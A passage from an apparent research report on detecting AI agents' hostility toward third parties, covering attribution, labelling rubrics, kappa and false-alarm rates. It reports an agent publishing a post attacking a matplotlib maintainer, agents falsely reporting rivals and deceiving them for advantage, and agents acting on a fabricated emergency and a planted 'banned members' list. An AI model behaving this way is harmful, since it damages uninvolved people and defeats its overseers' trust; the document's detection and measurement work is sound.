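A victim can rarely get that log. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the victim sees what the agent does but not whose account is behind it. The company that hosts the language model has records linked to accounts, but can't easily tell which of its sessions caused the harm. The paper proposes that an authorised body place a distinctive piece of text where the agent will read it, then ask the company to search its records from a narrow period for that text. The matching session might also show whether the owner had asked for an attack.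 In the matplotlib case, investigators might have had to ask several companies, because the owner switched between models from different providers. The method doesn't cover models that owners run on their own computers.

### Observable signs

Researchers can record what an agent wrote and did. They can't observe malice, and they don't need to decide whether the agent has any. The matplotlib incident shows four of the five most useful signs of hostility.

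| Sign | In the matplotlib incident | A harmless act that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| A named target | Shambaugh's full name is in the title | Naming the author of some faulty code |
| Attributed bad motives | The post blames his insecurity and his wish to protect a "little fiefdom" | Asking why someone rejected a change |
| A search for personal details | The agent looked for information about him beyond his code | Looking up whom to contact |
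| Threats | None in the passages Shambaugh quotes | Warning that an account will soon lock |
| Escalation to an audience | The agent published the post and linked to it in the project's discussion | Telling everyone in a building about a fire |

A second post by the agent makes the hostile reading more convincing. Among the lessons it listed were "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back".

A false statement about someone isn't necessarily hostile. When the news site Ars Technica covered the incident, its article included quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The site withdrew the article and apologised. The invented quotations could have damaged his reputation, but nobody seems to have meant them as an attack.

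An agent can also send hostile messages because it was told to. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a researcher posed as an agent's owner, made up an emergency in which a named person was planning violence, and told the agent to spread the news as widely as possible. The agent emailed everyone on its mailing list and tried to post the accusation on a social network for agents. Researchers who want to link hostility to noncompliance therefore have to record the agent's instructions as well as its messages.

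### Labelling a message

The first decision is how much text to label at once. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) provides a rubric for finding hostile private messages between AI agents that compete in simulations to advertise products, answer users' questions or catch fish from a shared lake. An LLM judge reads everything an agent did in one simulation run and chooses one of four labels: no messages, hostile, friendly coordination, or mixed.

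The run counts as hostile only if its private messages are mostly hostile. An agent that sent nineteen friendly messages and one threat would probably be labeled "mixed". That may be reasonable for describing the agent's general conduct, but the person who received the threat would want it found. To detect hostility toward third parties, it is better to label each message separately, with enough of the surrounding conversation to understand it, and then group related messages into incidents.

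Next, a coder needs to record whether the target is the user, the operator, a third party or nobody in particular. *Agents of Chaos* makes a similar distinction between an agent's owner and other people who deal with it. Existing rubrics often concern targets other than third parties. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes criteria for a model that responds to a user's insults by losing its composure, for example by mocking the user or telling them off. A detector built on those criteria would miss an agent that is polite to its user while attacking a stranger. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, the targets are rival agents, so a researcher would have to adapt and retest the rubric before using it on messages about people.

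After the target comes the act. Ye and Steinhardt's rubric counts three kinds of message as hostile:

- **Threats and attacks:** intimidating another agent, or trying to get it banned or boycotted.
- **Using rules as weapons:** appealing to rules or ethics in order to punish or hold back a competitor.
- **Deception for advantage:** deliberately misleading another agent in order to put it at a disadvantage.

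The rubric is useful because it doesn't depend on rude language. In one simulation, an agent privately advised a rival to tell a user that more trade with the United States was a very bad idea. The message was civil, but the agent's written reasoning showed that it hoped the user would dislike the rival's answer. The category about rules also fits much of the attack on Shambaugh, which accused him of discrimination to get a code change accepted. However, the rubric covers only private messages, so it would have excluded that attack. A rubric for third parties has to include public posts, emails, formal complaints and actions. An analysis of words alone could miss cases like another experiment in *Agents of Chaos*, in which an agent removed several people from a chat server after someone planted a list of "banned members" in a document it followed.

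Finally, the coder has to check whether the factual claims are true, what the agent knew, and who told it to send the message. When judging the agent's written reasoning, the coder can sensibly follow Ye and Steinhardt's criteria for rule-breaking, under which a bad plan doesn't count if the agent considered it and clearly rejected it.

### Three coded examples

Suppose the warehouse robot can send messages, and that Tom is a forklift driver who has never given it an order.

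| Message | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| To the safety manager: "Tom parked a forklift in front of the east exit at 14:05." | Camera footage shows the forklift there | Not hostile: an accurate safety report |
| To all staff: "Tom blocks exits because he doesn't care who burns. Keep him away from forklifts." | Camera footage shows the forklift there | Hostile: attributes a bad motive and demeans him in front of an audience |
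| To the safety manager: "Tom parked a forklift in front of the east exit at 14:05." | Footage shows a clear exit, and the robot's log says "Reporting Tom will get him moved off my aisle" | Hostile: a false report intended to damage him |

The accurate report may get Tom into trouble and make him feel attacked, but the manager needs to know about the exit. A detector that flagged every message with bad news about a named person would discourage agents from reporting hazards.

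The accurate report and the false one have identical wording, so no program could tell them apart from the text alone. A coder who had the footage but not the log couldn't rule out that the false report was an honest mistake. For a coder with neither, the right label would be "cannot tell".

Agents have falsely reported competitors in simulations. Ye and Steinhardt let agents report each other for breaking rules, and in their simplest version any report removed the accused agent from the competition. Some agents had received extra training on bad advice and insecure code, which had nothing to do with reporting. In the advertising and question-answering simulations, their reports were false much more often than those of agents trained on good advice and secure code. One of them planned to report a competitor because "it's always good to eliminate competition". Ye and Steinhardt regard their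 count of deliberate abuse as an underestimate because agents don't always write down such motives.

*Agents of Chaos* gives a real example of a warning that sounds accusing but isn't hostile. A researcher asked two agents to move a file. One refused and later warned the other that the researcher was making the same requests to both of them, which it called "social engineering" (manipulating someone into giving away access). The agent named the researcher and attributed a bad motive to her, but she had made those requests and was in fact testing whether she could manipulate the agents.

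### Human labels and kappa

Before using a program to label thousands of messages, researchers need a sample with human labels they can trust. At least two people should label these messages independently, using written definitions and without knowing which agent or experimental group each message came from. They should then compare their labels, settle disagreements and correct any unclear definitions.

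The share of labels on which two people agree can be misleading. If only one message in a hundred is hostile, two coders who label everything "not hostile" will agree every time without detecting anything. Cohen's kappa, usually written κ, corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement between coders, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Chance agreement depends on how often each coder uses each label.

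*You Shouldn't Have Asked* is a good example of how to validate an LLM judge, although its subject is how chatbots refuse. Li, Wang and colleagues describe each reply at three levels. They record whether the chatbot complied fully, partly or not at all. If it didn't comply, they record its reason (ethics, the developer's policy, inability or none). They also record how it worded the refusal, including whether it apologised, offered an alternative or explicitly presented the user's request or intention as wrong (a "negative stance").

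Two of the researchers independently labelled 100 replies, 77 of which were refusals, and settled their disagreements. They then had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 label the same replies, using their written definitions and 25 worked examples that were not among the 100, and compared its labels with their own.

For negative stance, the judge agreed with the human labels on 70 of the 77 refusals, or 90.9 per cent. The reported kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.79, implying that chance alone would have produced about 56.5 per cent agreement. For "explanatory preface", in which the chatbot explains before it refuses, agreement was higher, at 96.1 per cent, but kappa was only 0.55. The feature was rare, so almost every label was "no" and chance agreement was about 91 per cent.

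| Who labelled negative stance | Kappa |
|---|---|
| The two researchers | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.5 and the agreed human labels | 0.79 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and the agreed human labels | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.74 |

Others may find it hard to match the two researchers' near-perfect agreement, because the two had helped write the definitions and had practised on three earlier batches. With only 77 refusals, the difference between the two models could be due to chance.

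GPT-5.5 may not be able to detect hostility toward third parties, even though its kappa of 0.79 is encouraging, because negative stance concerns blame directed at the user. The definition includes a refusal that calls the user's request cruel but excludes one that politely tells the user that a named neighbour is a liar. Blaming a request can also be appropriate, such as when someone asks for help with a violent crime. Researchers would have to repeat the validation with messages about third parties, including accurate complaints and warnings.

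Ye and Steinhardt report that two LLM judges agreed on 81 to 89 per cent of agents, but the judges were assessing whether an agent had broken any of the simulation's rules, not whether it had sent hostile messages. The paper's counts give kappas of about 0.75 for the advertising simulation, 0.61 for the question-answering one and 0.62 for the fishing one. These figures use no human labels, so the two judges could be making the same mistakes.

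### Why most alarms may be false

Even an accurate judge can produce mostly false alarms when hostile messages are rare. In a hypothetical example, an agent company has 10,000 messages, of which 50 are hostile. Its LLM judge flags 90 per cent of the hostile messages (its sensitivity) and passes 97 per cent of the others (its specificity).

| | Hostile | Not hostile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | about 299 | about 344 |
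| Not flagged | 5 | about 9,651 | about 9,656 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 45 of the 50 hostile messages, but also about 299 harmless ones, so only about 13 per cent of the flagged messages are hostile. If the company automatically shut down every agent the judge flagged, most of those agents would have done nothing wrong. The judge would still be very useful if a person reviewed the flagged messages first, because the reviewer would read about 344 messages instead of 10,000.

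Kappa also depends on the proportion of messages that are hostile. On these 10,000 messages, the judge's labels agree with the true ones 97 per cent of the time, but kappa is only about 0.22. If researchers tested the same judge on equal numbers of hostile and harmless messages, agreement would fall to 93.5 per cent and kappa would rise to 0.87. This is another reason not to apply the result for negative stance to hostility toward third parties. Most of the models Li and colleagues tested took a negative stance in more than half of their refusals, whereas attacks on third parties are probably rare.

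The share of flagged messages also greatly overstates how common hostility is. In the example, the judge flags 3.4 per cent of messages, although only 0.5 per cent are hostile. Researchers who know the judge's accuracy can correct for this:

**true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

This gives (0.0344 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1), or about 0.005, which is correct. But a small error in the specificity estimate changes the result a lot. If the researchers mistakenly put specificity at 97.5 per cent, they would estimate 107 hostile messages instead of 50. If they put it at 96.5 per cent, the estimate would be negative. Estimating specificity to within half a percentage point takes about 4,500 harmless messages with human labels.

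A random sample of 100 messages would contain an average of 0.5 hostile ones, far too few to measure the judge's sensitivity. Researchers can add hostile messages from known incidents or have people write some. They should also have people read a random selection of the messages the judge passed, since otherwise they won't learn what kinds of hostility it misses.

### When a refused user turns on someone else

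Psychologists call aggression toward someone who did not cause the provocation "displaced aggression." The standard example is an employee who can't shout at the boss and shouts at the family instead. An AI refusal could plausibly have a similar effect, because refusals frustrate people and a chatbot is an unsatisfying target that nothing the user types will hurt.

A limited search of the research literature found no experiment in which an AI refused people's requests and researchers then examined how those people treated someone else. Such an experiment may exist, but for now the idea that refusals make users more hostile to other people is a hypothesis.

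Research on the abuse of machines mostly concerns hostility toward the machine rather than third parties. *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* (2018) cites studies in which verbal abuse made up between 10 and over 40 per cent of people's comments to artificial agents, though the abuse did not necessarily follow a refusal. The association in the paper's title also makes displaced aggression harder to identify. If people who abuse machines tend to be antisocial in general, a user who swears at a chatbot after a refusal and then insults a colleague might have insulted the colleague anyway.

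Another problem is that users who are refused differ from other users from the start, as in the logs that Kireyev studied. For example, someone who asks a chatbot to write a threatening letter to a former partner was already hostile before the chatbot refused.

An experiment avoids both problems by deciding at random who gets refused. In a suitable design, everyone asks a chatbot for help with the same harmless task. It helps one group, refuses another, and shows a third an error message. Everyone then moves on to what looks like an unrelated study, where they deal with a stranger who had nothing to do with the chatbot. The researchers could measure hostility in three ways:

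- **Later messages:** participants write feedback on the stranger's work, and coders who don't know which group each person was in label it for insults, threats and attributed bad motives.
- **Ratings:** participants score the stranger's competence and likeability.
- **Treatment:** participants decide how much of a bonus the stranger receives, or whether to spend a few minutes helping.

Treatment is the most convincing of these because it has real consequences for another person. Suppose people who got help give an average bonus of £1.40, people who saw the error message give £1.30, and people whom the chatbot refused give £1.20. A refusal then lowers the bonus by 20p in total, of which about 10p seems to come from not getting help and the other 10p from the refusal itself.

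A smaller bonus could also reflect a bad mood rather than aggression. Researchers could check by asking participants to rate something that can't be hurt, such as a photograph of a chair. If participants whom the agent refused dislike the chair as much as they dislike the stranger, they are probably in a bad mood. The stranger's work should also contain a small mistake, because people may need an excuse to be unkind. The effect is likely to be small, so an experiment needs about 400 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation.

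The wording of a refusal may matter more than the refusal itself. Li and colleagues found that 70 per cent of refusals gave an ethical reason, and that apologies had almost disappeared from the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models they tested. Even when requests concerned suicide or self-harm, about 40 per cent of refusals presented the request as wrong. They worry that such language may leave people feeling ashamed or provoked, but they studied only the chatbots' replies. An experiment could compare a plain refusal with one that blames the user, to test whether the greater threat to the user's self-image leads them to treat a third party worse.

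Records of real chatbot conversations are less useful because they don't show what a user later said to other people. They can still reveal some hostility, for example when a user asks for help with a polite complaint, is refused, and then asks for an insulting one. Researchers could adapt Kireyev's comparison of near-identical prompts to check whether refused users' later messages were more hostile toward the people they mentioned.

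Anger at a company's staff is harder to classify. After an airline's chatbot refuses to change a booking, the customer might shout at a helpline worker who didn't cause the refusal but does work for the airline. The customer may be blaming the airline rather than just looking for someone to shout at. To distinguish these motives, researchers could have some refused customers speak to the airline's helpline and others to an unconnected company's.
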